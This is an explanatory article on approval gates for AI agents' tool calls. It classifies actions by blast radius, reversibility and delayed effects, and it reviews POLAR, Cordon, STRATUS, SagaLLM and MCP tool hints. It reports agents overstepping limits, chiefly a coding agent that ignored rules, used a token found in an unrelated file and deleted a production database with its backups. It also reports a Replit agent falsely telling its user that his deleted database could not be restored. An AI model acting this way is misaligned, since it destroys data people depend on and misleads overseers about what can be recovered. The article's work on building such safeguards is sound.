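# Gating AI agents' actions by blast radius, reversibility and delayed effects

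## What an approval gate has to know about an action

An AI agent is an AI system that, besides producing text, uses tools to run code, call online services, edit files or send messages. Each request to a tool is a tool call. Companies now let agents work on live systems, so they need a rule for which calls may run unattended and which must wait for a person. A gate is a check outside the model that applies this rule by letting a proposed call run, refusing it, or holding it for approval. Software operators had a version of this problem long before agents, because one bad release can break a service for all its users. Their main solution was to make changes in stages, which suits some agent actions well but barely suits others.

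### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database those firms depend on. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

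The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. To get past the problem, it tried to delete a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It needed a token, a string that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also gave access to everything else in the account. One call took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups that Railway kept on it.

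Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover anything, and the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Reports conflict on how much data was recovered. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, which fits Crane's first post, but later statements from both companies contradict this. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes once he learned of the case, and the chief executive confirmed this to ABC News.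 Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said the customer had all its data back, recovered from off-site copies that Railway keeps against fires and hardware failures. The later version is more credible because Crane was angry with Railway and had every reason to object if the restored data had fallen short. Still, the claim that all the data came back is Railway's, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) said only that it was restored "apparently in full".

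Railway already had a remedy in its dashboard, the website meant for people, where customers had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume. Deletions through the API, the interface meant for programs, took effect immediately. Another customer was caught by this difference eleven days before the PocketOS case. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API call, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. No one in that exchange mentioned an AI agent, and immediate deletion was a risk for anyone using the API.

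Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. But Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so only copies the customer keeps elsewhere survive. When a user, dimau, asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to give to an agent, the person answering said that Railway has none and suggested instructing the agent to ask first.

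PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own rules already told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent afterwards to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken, which he and much of the press called a confession. That list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since a model will generate a plausible explanation for nearly anything on request. Crane's practical conclusion does not depend on it. He argues that instructions to a model are advice, and that the systems that carry out the request have to enforce the rules.

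Where the gate sits also matters. Anthropic describes an agent as four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls), the tools, and the environment in which they act. The PocketOS agent ran a one-line command that sent a web request, rather than using a tool labelled "delete volume". On the editor's side, that is the same kind of tool call as thousands of harmless ones. A gate in the harness could have caught the deletion only by examining the text of the command, whereas a gate at Railway's API would have caught it however the request was sent.

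### Three questions about an action

If a gate had stood in the way, whoever configured it would have needed to know three things to handle the call properly. The first is how much the action can affect if it is wrong, which operators call the blast radius and count in people, records or systems. The second is whether anyone can undo the action, and if so, who can and what that would take. The third is the delay to observable effect, which is how long it will be before anyone can tell that the action was wrong.

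The blast radius at PocketOS covered the whole business, including its clients' Saturday bookings, as well as the backups. Whether the deletion was reversible depended on who was trying to undo it. PocketOS could not, but Railway could, using copies that PocketOS had not known about. A Railway employee had nevertheless told the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April that such a deletion was permanent.

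Even the recovery was partial in one sense, because restoring the data did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday. The short delay, a matter of minutes, did not help, because the damage was complete before anyone could react.

An action's blast radius, its reversibility and the delay before anyone notices its effects vary independently. If an agent puts the wrong logo on every page of a shop's website, every visitor is affected, but someone notices within minutes and restores the old file. If it emails one client's contract to a stranger, only that client is affected and the stranger may reply within the hour, but nobody can undo the disclosure. If it files a single contract in the wrong folder, moving the contract fixes the mistake, but nobody looks for it until it comes up for renewal a year later. Each of these actions is bad on one count and mild on the other two, so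 a single risk score would hide what the gate should do about it.

Permission to use a tool does not determine an action's blast radius, its reversibility or how soon its effects appear. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes this point about reversibility and sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by what it would take to undo them. Under Railway's old rules, the same person, with the same rights over the same volume, could reverse a deletion made from the dashboard but not one made through the API. Blast radius and delay also vary under a single permission. A right to delete volumes covers both an empty test disk and a production database, and both a disk whose loss stops the business in minutes and an archive that nobody opens until the tax audit.

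Narrow permissions are still worth having. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whereas Railway's *Public API* describes an account token as able to perform any action its owner is allowed to take. But narrowing permissions only removes actions the agent does not need. The gate still has to answer the three questions about the remaining actions.

Having a person review every action is also impractical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's own products. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outsiders. Those few actions can still cause a large share of the harm, as PocketOS found with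 one call, but a reviewer who sees every call will spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

### What a staged rollout assumes

Operators limit the damage from their own mistakes with a staged rollout, in which they apply a change to a small part of a system first and extend it only if that part stays healthy. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the first part the canary and the rest the control. Both run side by side for a set time while the operator compares a few measurements, such as the share of requests that fail. The operator stops the rollout and returns the canary to the old version if it does clearly worse, and extends the change if the two look alike.

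Google gives the example of a release that makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. If the release runs only on a canary that takes 5% of the traffic, the failures amount to 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1% of all requests. That barely shows in the overall failure rate, so the operator has to measure the canary and the control separately.

It is harder to say how much this helps in practice. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is the company's own estimate, and even if it is right, the other three quarters need other defences.

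The method assumes that the operator can confine the change to part of the system and that any harm will appear in that part before the next stage begins.

Global changes break the first assumption, that harm stays within the canary. If every server reads the same configuration file, an edit to it can't be tried on a few servers first. The Cloudflare outages of late 2025 came from changes that spread everywhere within moments. The PocketOS call had the same problem on a smaller scale, because nobody can delete 5% of a volume as a test. The canary and control also often share machines or databases, and Google warns that a bad canary can then harm the control.

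A canary can look healthy because delayed effects have not yet appeared, as happened in the Azure outage of 29 October 2025. Google notes that failed requests show up quickly, while other measurements, such as queue length, need more time. However, a team that releases daily cannot watch each canary for a week.

After a bad software release, going back to the old version usually restores the service. With an agent that has deleted records or sent messages, stopping at the canary stage protects everyone else, but the people in the canary group have already been harmed.

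### A worked example: 200,000 dormant accounts

Consider a company that asks an agent to delete 200,000 dormant customer accounts. The case and all its numbers are pure invention, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The rule that picks out the accounts is wrong for 2% of them, so 4,000 owners lose an account they still wanted. Each of them eventually complains, after a delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 14 days. In other words, an owner who has not yet complained has the same chance of doing so on any given day, about 7%. The share of wronged owners who have complained by day *t* is

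1 − e^(−*t*/14).

If the agent deletes all the accounts at once, the expected complaints build up as follows.

| Time since deletion | Share of wronged owners who have complained | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 12 |
| 1 day | 6.9% | 276 |
| 2 days | 13.3% | 532 |
| 7 days | 39.3% | 1,574 |
| 14 days | 63.2% | 2,528 |
| 30 days | 88.3% | 3,531 |

Real owners would be less obliging, and some would never write in at all.

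Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one does what the company asked and has permission for every call, but the rule it follows contains a mistake. If the tool deletes one account per call, each call has a blast radius of one account, so a gate that checks each call separately will pass 200,000 deletions without flagging any of them as large.

The job divides into parts, so the first assumption of a staged rollout holds. The second is doubtful, because an hour after deleting everything the company can expect only 12 complaints from 200,000 deletions, and a small first batch would produce far fewer. Whether anyone can undo the deletion depends on how the company carries it out. With a 48-hour window for undoing it, like Railway's, about 532 of the 4,000 owners would have complained by the time the window closed. That is plenty of warning if someone recognises that the complaints come from the same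 mistake.

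## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

How the agent deletes customers' accounts determines whether the company in the example can get them back. The gate needs this information before the first deletion runs, and one way to supply it is to label each action in advance with a reversibility class. The class records who, if anyone, can undo the action and what that would require.

### The five classes

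Waghmare and Sufi pair each of their five classes with a default policy.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Run unattended |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Run, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
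| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can take the effect back or make up for it | Never run unattended |

R2 is defined by compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state, such as refunding a wrong charge. An R4 action can still go ahead if a person explicitly authorises it, so a person decides on both R3 and R4 actions. The software that Waghmare and Sufi released prompts a person about R2, R3 and R4 actions unless the operator changes its settings. For R0 and R1, the permissions in the agent's own software apply, so even an R0 call can trigger a prompt.

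R1 covers actions whose earlier state can be restored exactly. To qualify, an action must meet three requirements. There must be a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history the agent can reach or in a copy saved before the action ran. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that lists every old value provides the record, but it doesn't authorize anyone to write those values back, and outsiders may already have seen or used the new ones.

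For the PocketOS agent, deleting the volume was R3 at best, because only Railway could restore the data. A Railway engineer with access to the off-site copies could have undone the same call more easily. A class therefore describes an action by a particular agent in a particular system. It also assumes that the call succeeds as requested, so it does not cover tool malfunctions.

The ban on outside observers makes any deliberate disclosure R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for notifications that a system sends as a by-product of another change. They class these by how easily the agent can reverse the change itself. They admit that the boundary between deliberate disclosures and by-product notifications needs clearer guidance.

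*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It counts a sent email as compensable rather than irreversible, because the agent can send a correction. The paper is about how an agent can adapt with little extra work when a user changes the request halfway through a task. A correction is often enough for that, but not if the agent has emailed one client's contract to a stranger. For a gate, it is safer to label sent email R4, although this puts a meeting reminder in the same class as a leaked contract.

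Zhai and colleagues argue that only different tools can make an agent's actions easier to undo, not a better plan or a stronger model. For example, a service could add a way to cancel, or a workflow could leave the irreversible step until last. Railway made this kind of change when it extended its 48-hour window to deletions made through the API.

### Unknown tools and the role of arguments

A tool that nobody has classified gets R4, because with too lenient a label the agent may destroy something before anyone has looked at what the tool does. Too strict a label only makes a person answer an unnecessary question. The strict default also prevents a newly installed tool from running unattended merely because the list of labels is out of date. The drawback is that operators face extra interruptions until someone classifies the tool.

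Even a familiar tool often can't be classified by its name alone, because its effect depends on the arguments, the values the agent passes with the call. In the accounts example, the update tool might add a note to a record or set its status to "deleted". The PocketOS agent used a general tool for running commands, which can list the files in a folder or wipe a production database.

Waghmare and Sufi handle this by giving each tool a base class for its broadest effect and then adding rules that lower the class for particular arguments. The software tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or fits no rule, the base class applies. If a call has several effects, it gets the class of the worst one.

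A rule that lowers the class should describe a narrow form of the call that someone knows to be safe. Checking for dangerous words is not enough, because a database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes something. Such effects are easy to miss. An AI system that helped review the labels overlooked a web page search tool's option for naming an output file and proposed R0 for the tool.

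Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their rules, and the software returned the expected class every time. They derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the software applies the rules as written but don't test whether the rules are right.

Operators can also lower an action's class for their own system if they record a reason, such as saving a copy of a file before the agent edits it. They cannot do this for a disclosure, because a backup cannot undo someone having read the message.

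### Four steps of the account clean-up

The agent that clears out dormant accounts might take any of four steps, and the scheme classifies them as follows.

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag an account as dormant | R1 | The agent can clear the flag, and no customer sees it |
| Delete an account, with a 30-day restore that only an administrator can invoke | R3 | The record exists, but the agent has no authority to restore it |
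| Delete an account outright | R4 | No record of the earlier state remains |
| Email the account's owner | R4 | An outsider has received the message |

Flagging an account is R1 only if the company's system keeps the flag's old value and the flag doesn't trigger anything else. If flagging also locks the owner out, it becomes R3, which covers changes to access and availability. Similarly, the 30-day deletion wouldn't become R1 just because the agent could restore accounts by itself, since the owners would still lose access in the meantime.

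The R3 label also stops being accurate after 30 days, when the administrator can no longer restore the account and the deletion becomes irreversible, even though the agent has done nothing further. Under the example's assumptions, about 469 of the 4,000 wronged owners would write in too late. A label for a deletion with a restore period should therefore include the length of that period, and the registry that Waghmare and Sufi built has an optional field for it.

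Apart from flagging, emailing an owner to ask whether they still want the account is probably the least harmful of the four steps, yet it is in the same class as outright deletion because the classes measure only whether an action can be undone. A company that followed the default policies exactly would face a stricter rule for warning an owner than for deleting the account with a restore period. Waghmare and Sufi present reversibility as a separate question from severity, not a substitute for it, so a sensible gate would also depend on what the email contains and how many people receive it.

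### A score instead of a class

The five classes don't capture differences of degree. A cancellation that costs 2% of the price and one that costs 40% can both be R2, provided someone has agreed to bear the cost. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with a score between 0 and 1.

Before an agent's call runs, POLAR searches for a sequence of further calls that would undo it. The search uses the current contents of the database and a hand-written description of how the tools' effects relate to one another. These relations come in five types. In the scores below, *w* is a weight of at most 1 that expresses how confident the description's author was in the entry. The author also sets the loss by hand, to represent whatever the undoing calls fail to recover, such as a fee.

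| Type | Relation | Score of the step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | *w* | Setting a flag that another tool clears |
| T2 | The action can reverse itself while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the baggage on a booking |
| T3 | Another action makes up for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the fare difference |
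| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

T1 and T2 roughly correspond to R1, T3 to R2, and T4 and T5 to R4. POLAR has no counterpart to R3, the class for actions that someone else could reverse.

A sequence scores as much as its weakest step. In the version that Kang and colleagues evaluated, the gate refuses a call if the search finds no complete way back or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose, as an illustration, that a cancellation is of type T3, with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.20. Its score is

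0.95 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.76,

so the gate refuses it. With the same weight, the cancellation would pass if the loss were no more than about 0.16. Adding a perfectly reversible step to the sequence would leave the score at 0.76, while adding an email would bring it down to 0.

Taking the minimum means that one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a low score, however many harmless steps surround it. It also means that repeating an action does not change the score, so the score provides no check on blast radius. If one account deletion scored 0.90, a sequence of 200,000 such deletions would also score 0.90. POLAR does add up the losses along a sequence, but only to choose between ways back that have already passed the threshold.

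The score also combines how much is lost in reversing an action with confidence in the reversal. An exact inverse with a weight of 0.76 scores the same as the cancellation above, although the inverse might lose nothing and the cancellation certainly loses something. A passing score doesn't prove that recovery would work, because POLAR neither tests the reversal nor fully simulates the state that the call would leave behind.

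Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They used six models and attempted 150 runs for each model in each domain, both with and without the gate. They compared the average reward, which measures how well the agent completed its task.

With the gate, average reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of these were on airline tasks, where the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 0.351 to 0.462. In retail, five of the six models did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B fell the most, from 0.455 to 0.213. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, the two strongest models without the gate, lost reward in five of their six combinations.

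The retail losses may have come from how POLAR handled returns and exchanges. Customers often ask for these, but the description of the retail tools treats both as effects outside the system, so POLAR gave the calls a score of 0 and refused them. A gate that refuses every irreversible action will block ordinary business, because some irreversible actions are the right ones.

The rewards do not measure prevented harm either. POLAR refused 1,745 calls in the evaluation, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, so we don't know what share of the refusals protected anyone. Another test casts doubt on the scoring itself. Kang and colleagues reran the airline tasks with Qwen3-8B and allowed only exact inverses (type T1). The airline description contains none, so the gate refused practically every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when they allowed all three types that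 can earn a positive score. The two figures come from separate runs and their margins of error overlap, so the difference is not evidence that blanket refusal works better. But the results give no reason to think that searching for ways to undo actions did anything beyond making a weak model more cautious.

For most gates, the plain classes seem like the better starting point. An operator can test whether an agent has the authority to restore a file, but it is hard to say what observation would show that a weight should be 0.90 rather than 0.95. A graded loss makes most sense when the loss is money, such as a cancellation fee.

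### How far to trust the labels

Both methods depend on correct descriptions of the tools. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry, with AI assistance, that gives each of 536 tools a class and a reason for it. The registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are R4, and very few are in classes where an agent could undo its own changes.

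Tool makers already supply some information of this kind. The tools in the registry all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a server is a program that offers tools to agents, and its author can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own account, explains them:

- The read-only hint means that the tool changes nothing.
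- The destructive hint means that its changes can do more than add things.
- The idempotent hint means that an agent can safely repeat the same call. This differs from the use of the word by Zhai and colleagues, for whom an idempotent action changes nothing at all.
- The open-world hint means that the tool deals with outside parties.

If the author leaves the hints out, the standard's default assumption is that the tool can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outsiders. Many servers ship without hints, and the programs that run agents differ in how strictly they apply these assumptions.

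A server's author can also mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. While the project was designing these flags, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a program could use a flag it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the project called every such flag a hint and required programs to distrust it unless it comes from a trusted server. In practice, according to Model Context Protocol, most programs trust any server the user installed. The project recommends using hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, and advises developers to rely on firmer controls, such as network restrictions, when they need a guarantee.

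Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes to compare them with their own labels. Read-only tools became R0, and open-world tools that weren't read-only became R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the others R1. No combination of hints yields R2, because the hints have no field for a refund, a restore period or the name of the person who may restore something.

Waghmare and Sufi could verify hints for 481 of the 536 tools. The class translated from the hints differed from the registry's for 118 of these, about a quarter. It was stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether a gate set to consult a person for R2 and above did so. Judged by the registry's classes, a gate using the hints would have consulted a person unnecessarily for 41 of these tools and failed to consult one when necessary for 20. Ten tools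 in the registry's R4 class had a read-only hint.

These counts measure disagreement but do not establish which label is right, since the registry is itself a draft. A review of 150 tools by Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, gives some idea of how settled the draft is. He rated nine tools individually, approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches for another 139, and left two unrated for lack of evidence.

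Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. Most tools at the two ends of the scale kept their class (28 of 34 in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4), but agreement was much lower in between. Only one of the 31 R1 tools stayed in R1, and 20 of the 33 R3 tools moved up to R4. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery, and the definition of R1 depends on both.

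The 51% match rate is lower than a representative sample would give, because the review included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry gives a match rate of about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy. As the paper acknowledges, the single reviewer was not independent, having helped write the registry and seen the AI system's suggestions before deciding.

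An operator could reasonably use such a registry to identify the tools that only read data and those that need a person's decision. An R1 label, however, lets an agent make changes unattended on the assumption that it can undo them. Both the review and the paper's own recovery experiments gave reasons to doubt that assumption for particular tools, so the operator should test it on the system where the agent will run.

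### How often agents take irreversible actions

In the registry, 115 of 536 tools (21.5%) are irreversible. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, based on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of tools and the second is a share of calls. An agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends, so irreversible tools can make up a large share of the registry but a tiny share of calls.

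The accounts example shows how much the two can differ. If the agent has one tool for each of the four steps, half of its tools are R4. With those same tools, a run that only flags the 200,000 accounts makes no irreversible calls, while a run that only deletes them outright makes 200,000 calls, all irreversible.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found a similar gap between the tools developers publish and the tools people download. Of the 177,436 public MCP tools it examined, 67% were for software development, but these accounted for 90% of server downloads. Stein could not see whether agents used the tools after people downloaded them. Tools that act on their surroundings, rather than reading or analysing data, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, as estimated from downloads. Most of these actions are of moderate importance, such as editing files. Because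 the mix of tools is changing so quickly, an estimate of how often agents do something irreversible could go out of date within months.

Anthropic sampled individual calls, so its estimate gives more weight to long coding jobs with many repeated file edits than to short jobs that need only one or two calls. Some of the actions may also have been simulations or tests, which Anthropic could not always tell from real ones.

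More importantly, the ratings were made by Claude, Anthropic's own model, from the conversation surrounding each call, which often doesn't show whether an action can be undone. Whether a deletion is reversible depends on what backups exist, how long the provider keeps them and who may restore them. A model could not have inferred from the PocketOS agent's command that Railway kept off-site copies. Anthropic compared the ratings with internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the sampled calls by hand. It also checked Claude's related judgements about whether a human was involved in a call, and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

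Classification errors matter more when the category is rare. Claude marked about 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, as irreversible. If it wrongly marked just 0.5% of the reversible calls, a hypothetical rate, nearly 5,000 of those 8,000 would be errors. If instead it missed half of the irreversible calls and marked no others by mistake, the true share would be 1.6%. Most calls would be reversible in both cases, but an operator could not use the figure to predict how many approvals a particular agent will need. Anthropic also had no reliable way to group API calls into sessions, so the 8,000 might come from thousands of separate tasks or mostly from a smaller number of long mailing jobs.

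## Preparing and testing the undo before the action runs

A company can make more of an agent's actions reversible, but it has to prepare before each action runs. It can save the current state, postpone a deletion, hold outgoing messages until the agent has finished the task, or work out which further actions would make up for each step.

### Saving the earlier state

Capture means saving the state that an action will change so that someone can restore it. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical jobs, such as deleting dormant accounts, to a fixed script and using the agent to plan and track the work. The script would write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact operation that reverses the change.

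Waghmare and Sufi let such a copy lower an action to R1 (restorable by the agent) only if the operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. Before the call runs, the gate must also receive confirmation that the copy exists. If the copy fails, the action keeps its stricter class. The software checks only the declaration and the confirmation, so the operator still has to make the copy and provide a working way to restore it.

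If editing a private file sets off a payment, a change of access rights or an automated process, a copy of the file cannot justify a lower class for that effect. Deleting a customer's account might also cancel a subscription and free the username for someone else. Saving the account record would move an outright deletion only from R4 to R3, because the owner would still lose access for a time.

Capture may also prevent fewer approval requests than an operator hopes. Waghmare and Sufi simulated it on 2,158 recorded agent runs, which included 59 calls that added text to a file. Only 15 of these calls met the conditions for capture, and capture restored all 15 files exactly. Fourteen of the 15 came from runs in which someone had planted hostile instructions for the agent. Across the 1,209 ordinary runs, capture reduced approval requests from 1,904 to 1,903.

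### Postponing the deletion

The simplest way to prepare for undoing a deletion is to keep the data for a while. For example, a system can hide an account at once but erase it only after a retention period. The tool can do this without relying on the model. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. When an agent asks to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead. The system refuses destructive commands that it cannot undo.

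The retained copy has to be stored somewhere the original action can't reach. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups because they were on the volume the agent deleted. The agent's credentials also should not allow it to empty the backup store, or a second mistaken call could delete the copy needed to undo the first.

A company could also mark the dormant accounts for later deletion and leave their logins working. Marking an account is R1, and an owner who logs in can cancel the deletion. But owners who don't log in will have no reason to complain until their accounts are actually deleted, so the company still needs a restore period starting then.

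### Holding effects until a commit point

Nobody can take back an email once it is sent, but a system can delay sending it. A commit point is the moment when the system makes held changes permanent and releases held messages. Until then, it can discard them all.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that holds back the effects of the agent's actions until the task ends. When the agent edits a file, Cordon changes a separate working copy, and the agent's later steps read from that copy as if the edit had gone through. Emails, posts and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the held changes and messages together, along with a record of which earlier results went into each. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards everything. It can also hold a particular action for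 a person to approve.

Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single call shows. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and drafts a post for the company's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the post may expose the key. Cordon's record connects the post to the logs, even if the summary no longer contains the key verbatim.

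The team tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. An agent with no protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for the existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit point. The comparison favours Cordon because its developers built the stand-ins and designed the tasks around dangers that build up over several steps. One of the five risks was a clean-up command that deleted many files in a folder the agent was allowed to use. Cordon held the deletions as a set, so it could count them and block them.

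All 45 tasks were risky, so they don't measure false alarms. On samples from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one, and 100% in both cases on the other). The main drawback was delay, with the mean time for the risky tasks rising from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every approval request was granted.

Cordon's developers also scripted five failures and tested recovery from them in 15 trials. Cordon discarded the bad changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Two standard undo commands in Git, the version-control system programmers use, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never resume. When the developers added a command that removes stray files, the task could resume in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three trials were of a task in which file permissions had changed,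 and Git did not restore them.

These guarantees cover only tools whose changes Cordon can detect and hold back. Some tasks also can't hold every action until a final commit. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's reply before placing an order has to send its question partway through. After that, the company can only follow up or compensate.

### Undoing a series of steps in reverse

When a task fails partway through, the agent usually has to undo the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. STRATUS records each change and the state before it on a stack, and an undo agent reverses the changes starting with the latest.

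STRATUS decides whether to go back by measuring how unhealthy the service is:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights *w* are positive numbers. The repair agent records the severity, runs up to 20 commands and measures again. It keeps the result if the service is still running and the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the starting state. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the repair stands. In another, a bad software version raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

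Chen and Pan's team use these rules to prove that the severity is never above its starting level when a repair attempt ends. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. It also covers only the harm that the measure detects when the commands finish. In the accounts example, deleting 200,000 accounts would probably set off no alert in the first minute, so this rule would leave the deletion in place.

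STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, all now old models. A later review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), rates the evidence for STRATUS at level 2, compared with level 4 for several agent systems that companies have used in production.

Exact restoration is often impossible if a task involves other companies. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987, handles such tasks by pairing each step with a compensation. For steps T₁ to Tₙ with compensations C₁ to Cₙ, if step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

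Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of agents. In its design example, the agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, they cancel the other bookings in reverse order, from the Cologne hotel back to the outbound flight. The traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees. To make the cancellations possible, the system stores booking numbers, prices, cancellation rules and deadlines outside the model's conversation, so they remain available even if they drop out of the model's context.

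In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models on four planning problems and discussed the resulting schedules. In one problem, wedding guests had to reach a photo session by 3 pm, and an accident near the airport at 1 pm tripled travel times there. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had a driver leave for the airport just after 1 pm, although he had arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan. A stored log of completed steps should prevent this kind of mistake. Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the schedule from OpenAI's o1 feasible. The evaluation did not make or cancel any real bookings, so it is better evidence that agents need a reliable record of what they have done than that SagaLLM's compensations work.

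### Two tests for an undo

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's database and told him that nobody could restore it. Replit then restored it from saved checkpoints, according to IT Brew. An agent might also wrongly claim that a restore is possible, so an operator should test the undo before relying on it.

The recovery experiments by Waghmare and Sufi suggest what to check. In the first set, an agent edited a file after the system had saved a copy, and in some cases a colleague then edited the same file. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

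- Replace the whole file with the saved copy.
- Replace it only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit.
- Perform a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes.

They ran each combination on four small text files that differed in characters and line endings. All four files gave the same result every time.

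| After the agent's edit | Whole-file restore | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to decide | Left for a person to decide |

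In a fourth scenario, the system could not save a copy, and it withheld the agent's edit every time. This scenario brought the total to 48 observations.

A whole-file restore can match the saved copy exactly and still erase legitimate work that people did after the mistake. A test of the undo must therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that the later work is still there.

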